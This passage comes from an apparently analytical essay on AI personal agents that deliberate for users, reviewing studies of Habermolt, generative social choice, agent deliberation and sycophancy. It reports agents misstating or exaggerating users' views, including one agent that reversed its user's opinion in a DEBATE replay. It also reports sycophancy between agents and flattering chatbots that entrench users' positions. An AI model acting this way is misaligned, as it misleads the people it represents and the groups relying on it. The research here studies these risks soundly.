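In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote independently in one deliberation began with the words "Technical safety governance is", even though all but one of the agents in that deliberation had a substantial profile to work from. Across 772 opinions, those written from longer profiles were slightly more similar to the others in the same deliberation, with a correlation of 0.15.

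The obvious explanation is that the agents were falling back on the model default, as the digital twins in Peng and colleagues' study did. Low and colleagues add that the outside agents presumably ran on a wider range of models, so the similarity is probably not a quirk of one model, but they didn't check which models the agents used.

The comparison with interviews is weaker than it looks, because thirty-three opinions are very few and people who take the time for an interview about a topic may well have more unusual views on it than people who don't. The instruction to open with a clear claim may also explain some of the identical openings. Above all, the agents' opinions may be similar because their users really agree. Settling this would have required asking users to write their own opinions and comparing those with their agents' versions.

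If the agents do share a default, voting can't correct for it any more than averaging can. Suppose three of the five agents in the building know little about their users' views on noise, and all three rank C first because the model favors statements that ask people to be considerate. C then wins however the other two agents vote, even though most residents may not prefer it.

### Few users make corrections

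Habermolt relies on its users to catch such errors. They can edit their profile and any opinion, ranking or statement their agent has produced. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one.

The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Low and Duys suspect that people don't check on their agents when nothing depends on the outcome. They say that bringing users back, which the emails were meant to do, proved at least as hard as representing them or combining their views. A deliberation that set a real house rule might get more attention, at least from people with strong feelings about noise. A later section discusses what it means for users' preferences if they rarely revise.

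The few recorded complaints show what kinds of mistakes users notice. Low and colleagues examined 12 exchanges in which a user told the agent how it had misrepresented them. About half followed an email about an action that the researchers had selected as risky, so the complaints can't be used to estimate how common mistakes are. Often the agent had the right general view but stated it too strongly. For example, one user had it change a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others wanted their agent to add a second consideration to the one it had chosen, and one wrote that a passage "needs to be simpler". The ban on hedging may have caused some of these errors, since it forces an agent to state a weakly held opinion firmly.

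Nine of the 12 exchanges ended with a saved correction, and in two of those the user also rewrote substantial parts by hand. In one of the other three, a user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent accepted the point about history but kept its conclusion in favour of world government, and the user gave up.

When a user's complaint leads to a change in the profile, the change affects only what the agent says in later deliberations. If Tom's agent has exaggerated his dislike of music in twelve deliberations, he has to find and correct all twelve himself, so an agent that does more for its user can also create more work for them.

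### Statements people recognise and statements people can use

Low and Duys compare their procedure to a popularity contest that produces bland statements. To look for a better method, Low and colleagues used ten methods to produce a statement for each of ten deliberations. In some, a language model read all the opinions and wrote one statement directly. In others, a model wrote 15 candidates for the agents to rank, or each agent wrote a candidate that stuck closely to its user's view. The researchers also recounted Habermolt's rankings with another formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each statement's strength from its wins and losses against the others.

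The researchers wanted statements to be representative and actionable. To measure how representative a statement was, they had a language model read each agent's profile and opinion and decide whether that agent would prefer the statement to a baseline, which another model had written directly from the opinions. A score of 0.62 means the statement won 62% of these comparisons. The researchers counted only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two statements. The judging model also scored how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for something that reads like a law. C, the appeal to be considerate, would score about 1, and a rule with an actor, an action and a deadline would score 4.

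The researchers used two judging models, GPT-5.4 mini from OpenAI and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic. The table shows five of the ten methods.

| Method | Representative (GPT) | Representative (Claude) | Actionable (GPT) | Actionable (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own winner | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Habermolt's rankings, recounted | 0.57 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| One model writes directly (baseline) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
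| One model writes directly, told to be specific | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| A model writes 15 candidates, agents rank them | 0.24 | 0.36 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between how representative a statement is and how actionable it is. Habermolt's winning statements were the most representative, and those from the model told to be specific were the most actionable. This trade-off is plausible because every added detail gives someone a reason to object. For example, many of the agents that can accept C would reject "no music after ten".

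The evidence for the trade-off is much less clear than it appears from the averages. The specific statement's average score is 0.57, but the two judges disagree about whether agents like it at all. According to the GPT judge, agents would reject it in favour of the baseline about three times out of four. According to the Claude judge, they would prefer it 87% of the time, which makes it almost as representative as Habermolt's winner and nearly twice as actionable. If the Claude judge is right, simply asking a model to be specific could achieve nearly all of both qualities.

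In this comparison, the judging models only predicted what each agent would prefer, and neither the users nor the agents judged the statements themselves. "Representative" here therefore means, at best, close to what the agents had written, and those opinions may already have been too close to the model default. Under both judges, Habermolt's winner did at least slightly better than the baseline on both measures. This suggests that Habermolt's agents can write and rank their own statements without making the result less representative, although Low and colleagues had expected that approach to be a weakness.

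The winning statements were still vague, even though the platform tells agents to propose specific statements and rank vague ones low. Low and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite the winning statement more specifically. The agents would then need to vote again, because they hadn't voted for the rewritten text.

Having a single model write the statement also carries a risk that this comparison doesn't show. In Chooi and colleagues' experiment, GPT models wrote common-ground statements that did fairly well with a politically mixed set of personas but very poorly on abortion when all the personas were conservative. Even after the model read 20 of the personas' statements, 23% of voters had to be left out before no group could block the text it wrote, compared with about 18% for an existing statement picked at random. Giving the model descriptions of the personas lowered its figure to 11%,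 while the veto-based rule stayed at about 0.1%. If a group's opinions are far from the model's default, it is safer to let the members choose among statements than to have a model infer what they share.

### A set of statements in proportion to the group

Much of this difficulty comes from wanting only one statement. The building could instead publish two, A on behalf of three of the five agents and B on behalf of the other two. Nobody would have to settle for a statement asking people to be considerate, and residents would know roughly how many people supported each position.

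*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for producing such a set. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, usually starts from a fixed list of options. This method lets a language model write new ones, so the options include every statement someone could make on the topic.

Suppose five statements must represent 100 residents, 20 each. The model scores a possible statement by the lowest rating that any of its 20 keenest residents would give it, and looks for the statement with the highest score. The method adds this statement to the set, removes those 20 residents and repeats the search with the remaining 80. After five rounds, everyone has a statement.

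The researchers prove that the result meets a condition they call balanced justified representation. Let $n$ be the number of people, $k$ the number of statements, $u_i(\alpha)$ person $i$'s rating of a statement $\alpha$, and $\omega(i)$ the statement assigned to that person. The condition rules out any group $S$, statement $\alpha$ and rating $\theta$ for which

$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \qquad u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta \quad\text{and}\quad u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

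In the example, if any 20 residents would all rate the same statement at least 5 out of 6, at least one of them gets a statement that they rate at least 5. This holds for any statement that someone could write, not just those that people proposed. The guarantee does not cover a group of 15.

The proof assumes that the model can perfectly predict how any person would rate any statement, and can always find the best possible statement for any group. Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o against these assumptions in a survey about abortion. Its predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6, and when two ratings differed, it correctly predicted which was higher 86.7% of the time. It had far more information about each person than most personal agents would have. Participants had spent a median of 26 minutes on their written answers, and the model also saw how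 each of them had rated four other statements. Nobody can measure how close its statements came to the best possible ones, because there is no complete list of possible statements to compare them with.

In August 2024 the researchers used the answers of 100 US residents to generate five statements about abortion. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was clearly pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but also the view that it should be legal in cases of special hardship. Another 100 residents then rated the statements, and 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This result is impressive because a single statement about abortion would probably have had to avoid the main disagreement.

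The method itself looks less important when compared with a simpler one in the same trial. When the researchers just asked GPT-4o for five representative statements, 78 of the 100 residents gave their assigned statement one of the top two ratings. For both sets, the researchers saw people's ratings first, then assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that made the average rating as high as possible. Most of the success may therefore come from having five statements instead of one. As a rough check of the guarantee, the researchers looked for groups whose members would all have been better served by a statement from the other set. The largest such group had five people for the researchers' own set and nine for the simpler one, both below the 20 needed for a violation.

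### When the model makes mistakes

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up paper, shows how the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. If every predicted rating is within $\beta$ points of the truth, and the model can otherwise find the best statement, the weaker guarantee allows a group to be up to $2\beta$ points worse off than it should be. If the model's statements win only a fraction $\gamma$ of the support that the best statement would get, a group must be $1/\gamma$ times as large for the guarantee to protect it. Among 100 people, with predictions within one point and $\gamma = 0.8$, the guarantee would protect groups of 25 instead of 20, and only against being more than two points worse off. Since $\beta$ has to cover the worst error, the average error of 0.93 in the earlier survey doesn't mean that $\beta$ was about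 1.

Their version also limits the total length of the statements instead of their number. If 80 people share 160 words, each person is entitled to two words, and a group of 20 can claim a 40-word statement. A position that 90% of people hold therefore gets 90% of the text.

Boehmer and colleagues tested the new version with GPT-4o on three collections of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 people about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. Its average ratings were between 3.39 and 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 6, higher than those of all four alternatives on each collection. To test the guarantee, they took 100 other statements for each collection and checked whether a large enough group would have been entitled to any of them. Under the guarantee, no group should have been, but between 5% and 19% of the statements failed the check. For the alternatives, between 13% and 68% failed.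 These figures are also predictions. Nobody could ask the reviewers what they thought, so the researchers used ratings from a separate GPT-4o prompt and treated them as the truth.

The method is also slow, taking between 31 and 65 minutes per set, mostly spent waiting for the language model. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, address a related problem, in which an AI system has to consult simulated people before it answers a contentious question. Out of perhaps 1,000 simulations, their method picks about ten whose answers represent the rest in proportion. They prove that the 1,000 can also represent a population of millions, though how well depends on how faithful the simulations are. In tests on political questions and personal advice, their method represented the pool of simulations better than random selection did,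 but they had no ratings from the people themselves. A similar method could let a large network of personal agents avoid consulting every agent on every question, although users whose agents were not chosen might doubt that they were represented.

A set of statements doesn't make the decision, so the residents would still need a vote or a bargain to choose between quiet from nine and music until midnight. For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend a safeguard that could also work for agents. Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as the model's, and they would adopt the model's set only if no participant's statement revealed a group that the set had overlooked. Users would have to cast these votes themselves, because if their agents voted for them, the same mistaken profile could produce both the set and the votes that approved it.

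## Whether agents reason across differences

Five residents' agents might discuss evening noise and all end up in favour of quiet from eleven. They may have started from their users' different views and found reasons to agree, or they may have already held nearly the same view, as the similar opinions on Habermolt suggest, and taken turns elaborating on it. The two discussions could read much the same, because language models tend to be polite and give reasons in either case. To tell which happened, someone has to record the agents' views before and after they talk.

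### Five agents in a citizens' assembly

Flechtner did this for groups of five agents on twelve questions that real citizens' assemblies had discussed, such as Swiss healthcare, begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala and the future of an old bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Each agent first filled in the survey behind the Deliberative Reason Index, which compares how much participants agree on reasons with how much they agree on policies. The agents then spoke for two rounds in random order, and each could see everything the others had said. Finally, each agent was given the transcript and its earlier answers, and told to update those answers.

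Some groups got only a short prompt telling them to deliberate. Others got a longer one, which asked them to be respectful, argue for the common good and engage with each other's arguments, and warned them against agreeing too soon. The remaining groups answered the survey twice with no discussion in between, to show how much answers change without it. Eleven line-ups of models, twelve topics, three treatments and five repeats make 1,980 runs. The line-ups used leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Two line-ups mixed models from different companies.

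The table compares the agents with people. The agents' figures are for the longer prompt, except that the first row covers both prompts.

| Measure | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Gain on the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Spread of views before the discussion | 18.78 | 6.51 |
| Spread of views after the discussion | 17.57 | 6.77 |

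For the first row, software scored how well speakers justified their positions, respected each other and responded to opposing views. The human score comes from Europolis, a discussion event for citizens of several European countries. The agents scored about as well as the people, and their scores varied far less. Judging by their transcripts, the agents seem to deliberate competently.

The agents did less well on the index, gaining about 30% as much as humans did. With the short prompt, they gained even less, and possibly nothing.

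The spread of views is the average distance between two participants' survey answers. If Tom rates two considerations 1 and 5, and Marta rates them 4 and 1, they differ by 3 and 4, so the distance between them is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. Flechtner calculated this across the whole survey, after putting all the questions on a common scale. The agents began about a third as far apart as people did. People moved closer together as they talked, while the agents moved very slightly further apart. In the transcripts, Flechtner found that agents rarely defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to differ, they were usually developing different parts of a shared position.

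Flechtner concludes that the agents' discussions are "procedurally excellent, epistemically shallow". But the experiment's design largely caused the low starting spread, because most groups consisted of five copies of one model that received the same prompt and had nobody to represent, so they had little reason to disagree. The mixed groups are more informative, because their agents at least came from different companies. Their starting spread was about 9.5, still only half the human figure.

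Similar agents also have less room to improve on the index. If five agents gave identical answers before talking, each pair would agree perfectly on reasons and policies, and the group would start at the maximum score of 1. A small gain can therefore mean either that the agents reasoned badly together or that they had few differences to reason about.

### Twelve topics and two tests

Whether the agents gained anything depends on the statistical test. One test shuffles the labels "discussion" and "no discussion" among the runs on each topic. A gain as large as 0.029 would rarely appear by chance under this shuffling (p = 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons). Flechtner also redrew the twelve topics at random many times to see how much the result depends on the choice of topics. The gain ranged from −0.004 to 0.076, which includes zero. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, a conference abstract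 on the same runs, calls the gain "small but reliable" (p = 0.005) but adds that the effects are not significant after correction at the level of topics.

These results are compatible because shuffling tests whether discussion made a difference on these twelve topics, whereas redrawing the topics tests whether it would probably make a difference on others. The second test is the relevant one for somebody whose agent is about to discuss a new topic, and for that purpose the study is small, because its 1,980 runs cover only twelve topics. The human gain is also uncertain, with a range from 0.026 to 0.196. This overlaps with the agents' range, so we can't be confident about how far the agents fell short.

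The index rose most on the Fremantle bridge, by about 0.24, and fell on Swiss healthcare and begging in Uppsala. If the 0.24 refers to the same comparison as the average gain of 0.029, the other eleven topics gained only about 0.01 on average.

Flechtner explains this pattern by how directly reasons lead to policies. Someone who thinks the timber bridge is irreplaceable will probably want to keep it, and someone who thinks the town shouldn't be tied to its past will probably accept a new one. If an agent's ranking doesn't fit its reasons, the discussion may reveal the mismatch. On Swiss healthcare, though, two people may both want lower costs for ordinary families, but one concludes that the state should control drug prices and the other that insurers should compete harder. Repeating the shared reason doesn't help because they disagree about what follows from it. On begging, people may even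 dispute whether compassion could ever support a ban.

This is plausible, but it relies heavily on one bridge. The results for single topics are not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Flechtner calls claims about them suggestive. The bridge also raised questions of value as well as technical ones. Some Fremantle residents cared deeply about it as heritage, and one of the personas in the follow-up study calls replacing it "an act of cultural erasure". A local, concrete question can still involve conflicting values, as the noise in Tom and Marta's building does.

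### Giving the agents different opinions

In a pilot of 60 runs with two models, Flechtner gave agents real people's opinions on three topics: the bridge, Swiss healthcare and Australia's energy supply. For each topic, an algorithm sorted the members of the real assembly into five clusters by how they had rated the considerations before deliberating. A language model then described each cluster's outlook, using the five considerations on which the cluster differed most from the average. Flechtner accepted a description only if a second model could identify most of those considerations from the text. Each of the five agents in a group received one of these descriptions as its persona.

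| Measure | Agents with personas | People |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of views before the discussion | 27.7 | 18.8 |
| Change in the index | −0.058 | +0.099 |
| Change in agreement on considerations | +0.066 | +0.077 |
| Change in agreement on policies | −0.008 | +0.104 |

The personas made the agents disagree, even more than people do. But the index didn't improve, and its slight fall could easily be due to chance. The agents' agreement on reasons rose nearly as much as people's did, but their policy rankings hardly changed. People had shifted more on policies than on reasons.

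The index casts doubt on Flechtner's inference that the agents tended to adjust their reasons to fit the policies they already favoured. If they had, the gap between agreement on reasons and agreement on policies should have narrowed, and the index should have risen. Suppose two agents begin with a correlation of −0.30 on both considerations and policies, which gives a perfect index of 1. If the correlations then change by the average amounts in the table, they become −0.234 on considerations and −0.308 on policies, so the gap grows to 0.074 and the index falls to about 0.85. It seems more likely that the agents made concessions to each other's reasons and left their policy rankings alone.

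The personas are also crude substitutes for people. In the energy assembly, three of the five personas came from clusters of one, two and two people, while a cluster of 14 of the 29 members got only one. Because each description concentrated on what was most unusual about its cluster, the agents probably held sharper views than most of the people they represented. This may be why their spread exceeded the human figure of 18.8, though that figure is an average over all twelve topics and only a rough benchmark for these three. No individual told these agents what to argue or could say whether they had argued it well.

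### Should an agent change its mind?

Tom hasn't heard the arguments his agent heard, so the agent arguably should keep his preferences unchanged. On this view, the agents in the pilot were right to keep their policy rankings stable.

The instructions support this reading. The prompt told each agent to adopt its viewpoint "consistently in both survey responses and deliberation contributions", and the persona texts described which policies that viewpoint would support. The agents may have kept their policy rankings simply because they were following orders. (The survey after the discussion also told them to update their answers, so the orders conflicted.)

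The point also applies beyond the pilot. Suppose five perfectly faithful agents answer the survey exactly as their users would, discuss the question, and then answer the survey again for users who haven't heard the discussion. Their answers stay the same, so the gain on the index is zero and the spread of views does not change. Flechtner treats a gain on the index as necessary for deliberation, so these agents would fail the test because they are faithful. The test therefore suits an agent that thinks for itself in the discussion, but it can't show that an agent represents someone badly.

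Flechtner has a reasonable answer to this. The paper mainly objects to treating a model's contributions as reasoning that already carries weight in a group's decision, and it accepts uses in which people keep authority over the decision. Agents that only present fixed positions at a meeting have not deliberated for their users. If the organiser then says that the residents have deliberated, that is false, even if every agent represented its user faithfully.

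An agent should also represent its user's reasons faithfully, since they belong to the user as much as the preferences do. Suppose Tom's agent leaves the discussion still asking for quiet from nine, but now rates "people should be free to enjoy music at home" much higher than Tom does. Marta would misunderstand Tom's views and might base her next offer on them. The agent should keep one record of what Tom thinks and another of the arguments that might change his mind, and let him decide whether he accepts those arguments. The pilot's survey allowed only one set of answers, so it could not show whether an agent had made this distinction.

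### Single models against people

Flechtner also draws on a study of single models by Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2025), who gave the same kind of survey to 54 language models and compared the answers with those of 526 people in 24 deliberations. On average, the people scored 0.34 on the index and the models 0.18. People did better in 19 of the 24 cases, but they consistently outperformed only 23 of the 54 models. The other 31 did about as well as the people.

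The comparison favoured the people because they had already deliberated when they answered, while the models had neither taken part nor seen a transcript. The models also had no profile of anyone, so the study measures how well a model's own answers fit the pattern of a human group, not how well it would answer for Tom. Flechtner uses the result to question whether models can represent absent people, which goes further than the result supports.

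The study is more useful for judging whether newer models will solve the problem. Among the 54 models, larger and newer ones did not reliably score higher, and neither did those that reason at length before answering. Developers have since replaced the models in Flechtner's 1,980 runs with stronger ones, which might reason together better. Progress in mathematics or programming may not carry over, though, because developers can check a proof automatically but have no answer key for a question about begging in Uppsala.

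### Drifting together

Flechtner's main runs seem to conflict with several studies in which agents converge too much. This is probably because the agents in those studies started further apart. Agents that start with nearly the same view can't converge much further.

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to personal agents. Its data cover 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four. Across the groups, they discussed 107 controversial statements, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Each person privately rated a statement from 1 to 6 and gave reasons, then met the other three one at a time. In each meeting, both people wrote a short post and chatted for four minutes. Afterwards, everyone privately rated the statement again.

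The researchers then built an agent for every participant, using that person's demographic details, first rating, reasons and first post. The agents repeated the discussion among themselves. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the spread of private ratings within a group fell by 0.34 points on average, compared with only 0.10 among the people. Both people and agents tended to move towards their discussion partner's view, but the agents moved too readily.

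In one case, a participant thought the mainstream news was biased and owned by billionaires, and gave the lowest rating to the statement that it does a good job. The participant still called the news "very biased" in the last round, but the agent announced "a change of heart", praised fact-checkers and ended up giving the statement the highest rating. If it had been negotiating for the participant, it would have told the group the opposite of what the participant believed, even though it had that opinion in writing from the start.

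Training can reduce this. After Chuang and colleagues trained the model on other groups' conversations, the spread of private opinions fell by 0.06, slightly less than it did among people. Two other small models also moved closer to the human pattern, even on topics that were not in their training data. The trained agents still made errors in predicting how individuals would change their minds, so a group of agents could show the right amount of disagreement and still misrepresent the people in it.

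Agents may also lose the facts their users give them. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a "yes" or "no" position and part of the background to a moral dilemma or news story. After three rounds, the agents had stopped mentioning between 22% and 72% of the facts that mattered most to the question. GPT-4.1 agents discussing the news lost 68% when they talked to each other, but only 19% when they restated their positions for three rounds without hearing the others. The surviving facts were more general than the lost ones. Tom's agent might begin by saying that he gets up at five, and by the third round the group may agree only that "residents have different schedules".

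These percentages probably overstate the harm. A fact counts as lost if no agent repeats it in the last round, even though it is still in the transcript. People don't repeat everything in their closing remarks either. But the discussions sometimes made judgements worse. In clear-cut moral cases that a single model had judged correctly from the full story, groups of agents were wrong 19% of the time.

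The groups also tended to end up on the side that the model favoured on its own. The final majority took that side in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and on who could talk to whom, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Good discussion could also produce some of this tendency, because the facts may support that side.

Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions much further apart, but it made little difference to how many facts survived. A developer can therefore stop Tom's agent from giving up his position without making it much better at explaining his reasons. Mixing models from different companies helped more with facts. In such groups, 60% of the important facts in the news stories survived, compared with 36% in groups that used several versions of OpenAI's models. This fits the somewhat wider starting spread of Flechtner's mixed groups, and it suggests users would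 be better off if their agents did not all come from one supplier.

One reason for the drift may be sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever they are talking to. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) finds that sycophancy between agents makes them stop disagreeing before they reach the right answer, and leaves them less accurate than a single model. The paper tested questions that have a right answer, but a negotiation over quiet hours has none, so nobody would notice from the result that the agents had given in too soon.

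### An experiment with real users

None of these studies shows what happens to a person whose agent has deliberated in their place. Chuang and colleagues come closest, but their participants never delegated anything or saw what their agents had done. Veri's *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes* describes a test of whether models built on the outlooks of real assembly members can reproduce those members' reasoning. That would check the agents more thoroughly, but it would still not involve the people they represent.

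A decisive experiment would start with groups of five people who disagree about a real question. Each person would fill in a survey on the question and then talk to an agent, which would predict their answers without seeing them. If the users' answers have a spread of 19 and the agents' predictions a spread of 7, the agents have lost most of the differences between users before their discussion begins, and any agreement they reach is weak evidence that the users could agree.

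The agents would then deliberate, and could suggest changes to their users' views but not make them. The researchers would divide the groups at random among four treatments:

- The users deliberate in person and don't see what their agents said.
- The users read their agents' discussion and accept or reject each suggested change.
- The users read a neutral summary of the arguments that is just as long.
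- The users do nothing and answer the survey again after the same interval.

Everyone would fill in the survey again, and the index would measure the users' own answers. If those who read their agents' discussion gained about as much as those who met in person, and more than those who read the summary, the agents would have conveyed people's reasons to one another. If the summary worked equally well, people would have learned from the arguments but wouldn't have needed personal agents to do so. If the agents agreed among themselves but their users rejected the changes, the agents would not have reconciled the users.

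Such an experiment would need more topics than Flechtner's twelve, and more of them would have to be contested. Halving the uncertainty would take about 48 topics, because uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of topics. The users should also have something at stake, such as a rule that will bind them, because people who lose nothing from a bad answer may accept whatever their agents suggest.

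## How delegation can distort or entrench preferences

People who accept whatever their agents suggest may come to want things they did not want before, or keep wanting things they would otherwise have given up. An agent distorts its user's preferences when it presents a view the user does not hold. For example, Tom might call his neighbours' drumming a nuisance, and his agent might tell them he finds it unbearable. An agent entrenches a preference when the user's view hardens because the agent keeps acting on it or confirming it. Tom might have got used to the drumming by Christmas if his agent had not assured him every week that he was right to be angry.

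An agent can also misstate what its user said through an ordinary mistake. Tom's agent might write "Tuesday" where he said "Thursday", but he would correct this as soon as he saw it, and other agents would make different mistakes. Distortion is more serious because it tends to shift many users' stated preferences in the same direction, and because users often approve the distorted version when they read it.

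Views may also change or harden for good reasons. If Tom learns that Marta practises for paid work and decides to put up with more noise, she has persuaded him. He was given a reason he could have rejected, and he would probably stand by his new view if someone explained how he came to hold it. He would feel differently if he learned that he had changed his mind because his agent kept describing him as easy-going.

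### Profiles that go out of date

Suppose Tom moves to a later shift in June and no longer gets up at five. If nobody updates his profile, his agent will keep asking for quiet from ten. On Habermolt, an opinion that an agent wrote in March still counts in October, even if the user has since changed their mind. Low and colleagues add that when a user edits what the agent wrote, the edit doesn't show whether the agent was wrong or the user now thinks differently.

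Out-of-date profiles distort people's preferences and could also entrench them. After his agent has objected to music in a dozen discussions, Tom's neighbours may think of him as the man who hates music, and he may find it awkward to admit that he no longer minds. This is plausible, but the trials of personal agents have not followed users long enough to show whether it happens.

Krier wants an agent to follow its user's views as they develop, and contrasts this with elections, which record people's views on a single day. A profile from six months ago is more up to date than a vote from three years ago, but voters know when they last voted. Tom may not know when his agent last updated its profile of him, or that it still relies on what he said in the spring.

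### Agents that flatter their users

Sycophancy can make agents give in to each other too easily. But an agent that is sycophantic toward its own user can make that user less willing to compromise.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 11 language models took the user's side. It used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had voted that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but on average the models said that 51% of them were not at fault.

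The researchers then had 800 people talk to a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict in their lives. Half got a chatbot told to treat their behaviour as reasonable, and half got one that did not flatter them. Afterwards, those with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. Yet they trusted their chatbot more and rated its answers more highly. In an exploratory analysis, the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view.

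A small shift of this kind could prevent a deal. Suppose Marta would stop drumming at 11.00 on a Friday if she had to, and Tom would put up with it until 11.30, so any time in that half hour would be acceptable to both. If flattery makes each of them 20 minutes more demanding, Marta won't stop before 11.20 and Tom won't accept anything after 11.10, so no time is acceptable to both. But Cheng and colleagues measured how people felt about a conflict, not what terms they would accept, and Marta could be convinced that she is in the right and still take a good offer.

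There is also strong evidence that ordinary chatbots do not push people towards extremes. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave each of 1,500 people ten tasks from a set of 30, such as sharing money with a stranger, contributing to a common fund or forecasting share prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others talked to an ordinary chatbot or to one told to be more sycophantic.

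The ordinary chatbot flattered people, giving 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than those who decided alone. The extra-sycophantic chatbot brought them together less, but it still did not drive them apart compared with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

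Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a more candid one, but did not include a group without AI. Their result suggests that a developer can make an agent better or worse for its user's relationships. Conlon and Schwardmann's result suggests that even a somewhat flattering agent may be better than none, because it also mentions things the user had overlooked. But their participants were not in a dispute with anyone and had only just formed their leanings, whereas Marta has been annoyed with Tom for months and her agent hears only her side.

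Conlon and Schwardmann's finding is also less reassuring about distortion than about entrenchment. If a chatbot gives everybody similar advice, their choices will move closer together. People became more accurate in tasks with a right answer, so the advice evidently helped there. In matters of taste or values, we can't tell whether people understood their own wishes better or adopted what the model suggested. They felt more confident that they had chosen well, but they might also have felt that way if the model had swayed them without their noticing.

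### Wording that the model supplies

An agent has to put its user's view into words, and the wording can change how strong the view seems. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults about three political proposals each. For every proposal, participants rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. A language model then wrote a new paragraph from either the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and the participant could edit it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

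On a 100-point scale, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when the model helped them. They also seemed more optimistic, less angry and much better educated. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT had broadly the same effects. The effects were weaker but still present when the model only rewrote the person's own paragraph.

The participants could correct this, but they edited only 23% of the drafts, mostly in small ways. In 63% of cases they preferred the model's paragraph to their own, and about half of those times they said it reflected their opinion better. Yet when asked in general terms, most disliked the idea of AI making their political views look more extreme. Even when a user has read an agent's text, their approval is therefore weak evidence that the text is faithful, and few users on Habermolt ever revise anything.

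Perhaps the model sometimes expressed people's views more accurately than they had. Someone with firm opinions may write hesitantly, and the readers compared the model's paragraph with the writer's own, not with what the writer actually thought. Apparent confidence did rise most, by about 18 points, for people whose own writing seemed least confident, and by fewer than 3 points for those who already seemed very confident. But some of the hesitant writers must have been unsure, and the model made them sound sure too.

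An agent may move its user's position towards the model default and then state that position too firmly, so this is compatible with the finding that digital twins give less varied answers than people do. Röttger and colleagues likewise found that the model's paragraphs made people seem more alike on most of the qualities they measured.

Exaggeration may even benefit the user at first. In follow-up experiments, readers were more willing to trust writers with real money when AI had written their text. The AI-written text was also more persuasive, but only where the model had changed the writer's image a lot. In a negotiation, Marta might give up an hour of drumming because Tom's agent made a mild irritation sound like a serious grievance. Tom would get a quieter evening he barely wanted, and they might miss a better trade.

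The words an assistant suggests can also change what the user believes. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both what these people wrote and what they said in a survey afterwards. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told AIhub that writing with an assistant doesn't feel like being persuaded, because people think they are expressing their own thoughts (*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, 2023).

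*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a later study with 2,582 participants, found the same effect with an assistant that completed people's sentences. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most participants didn't notice the bias or its influence on them.

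That study also helps separate this effect from persuasion. Some participants only read the same suggestions as plain text, and the suggestions influenced them less than they influenced people who received them while writing. Part of the change therefore came from people using the suggested words in their own text, not from the arguments alone.

In both experiments, the researchers deliberately biased the assistant, whereas a personal agent is supposed to represent its user's views. The risk is greatest where the user's profile has a gap and the model fills it with a default view. Users of personal agents also write less than these participants did. Tom may only glance at a finished statement, which should influence him less than completing it himself, but he may see dozens in a year.

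### An illustration of drift

Small changes can add up if they all go the same way. In an invented example, a user's view on some question is 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the model's default is 5. Each round, the agent states the midpoint between the user's current view and the default. The user reads this and moves a fifth of the way towards it.

In the first round the agent says 6.5, and the user moves from 8 to 7.7. The gap between the user and the default has shrunk from 3 to 2.7, or by 10%, and it shrinks by another 10% every round. If $x_t$ is the user's view after $t$ rounds, then

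$$x_t = 5 + 3 \times 0.9^{\,t}$$

| Rounds completed | User's view | What the agent says next | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
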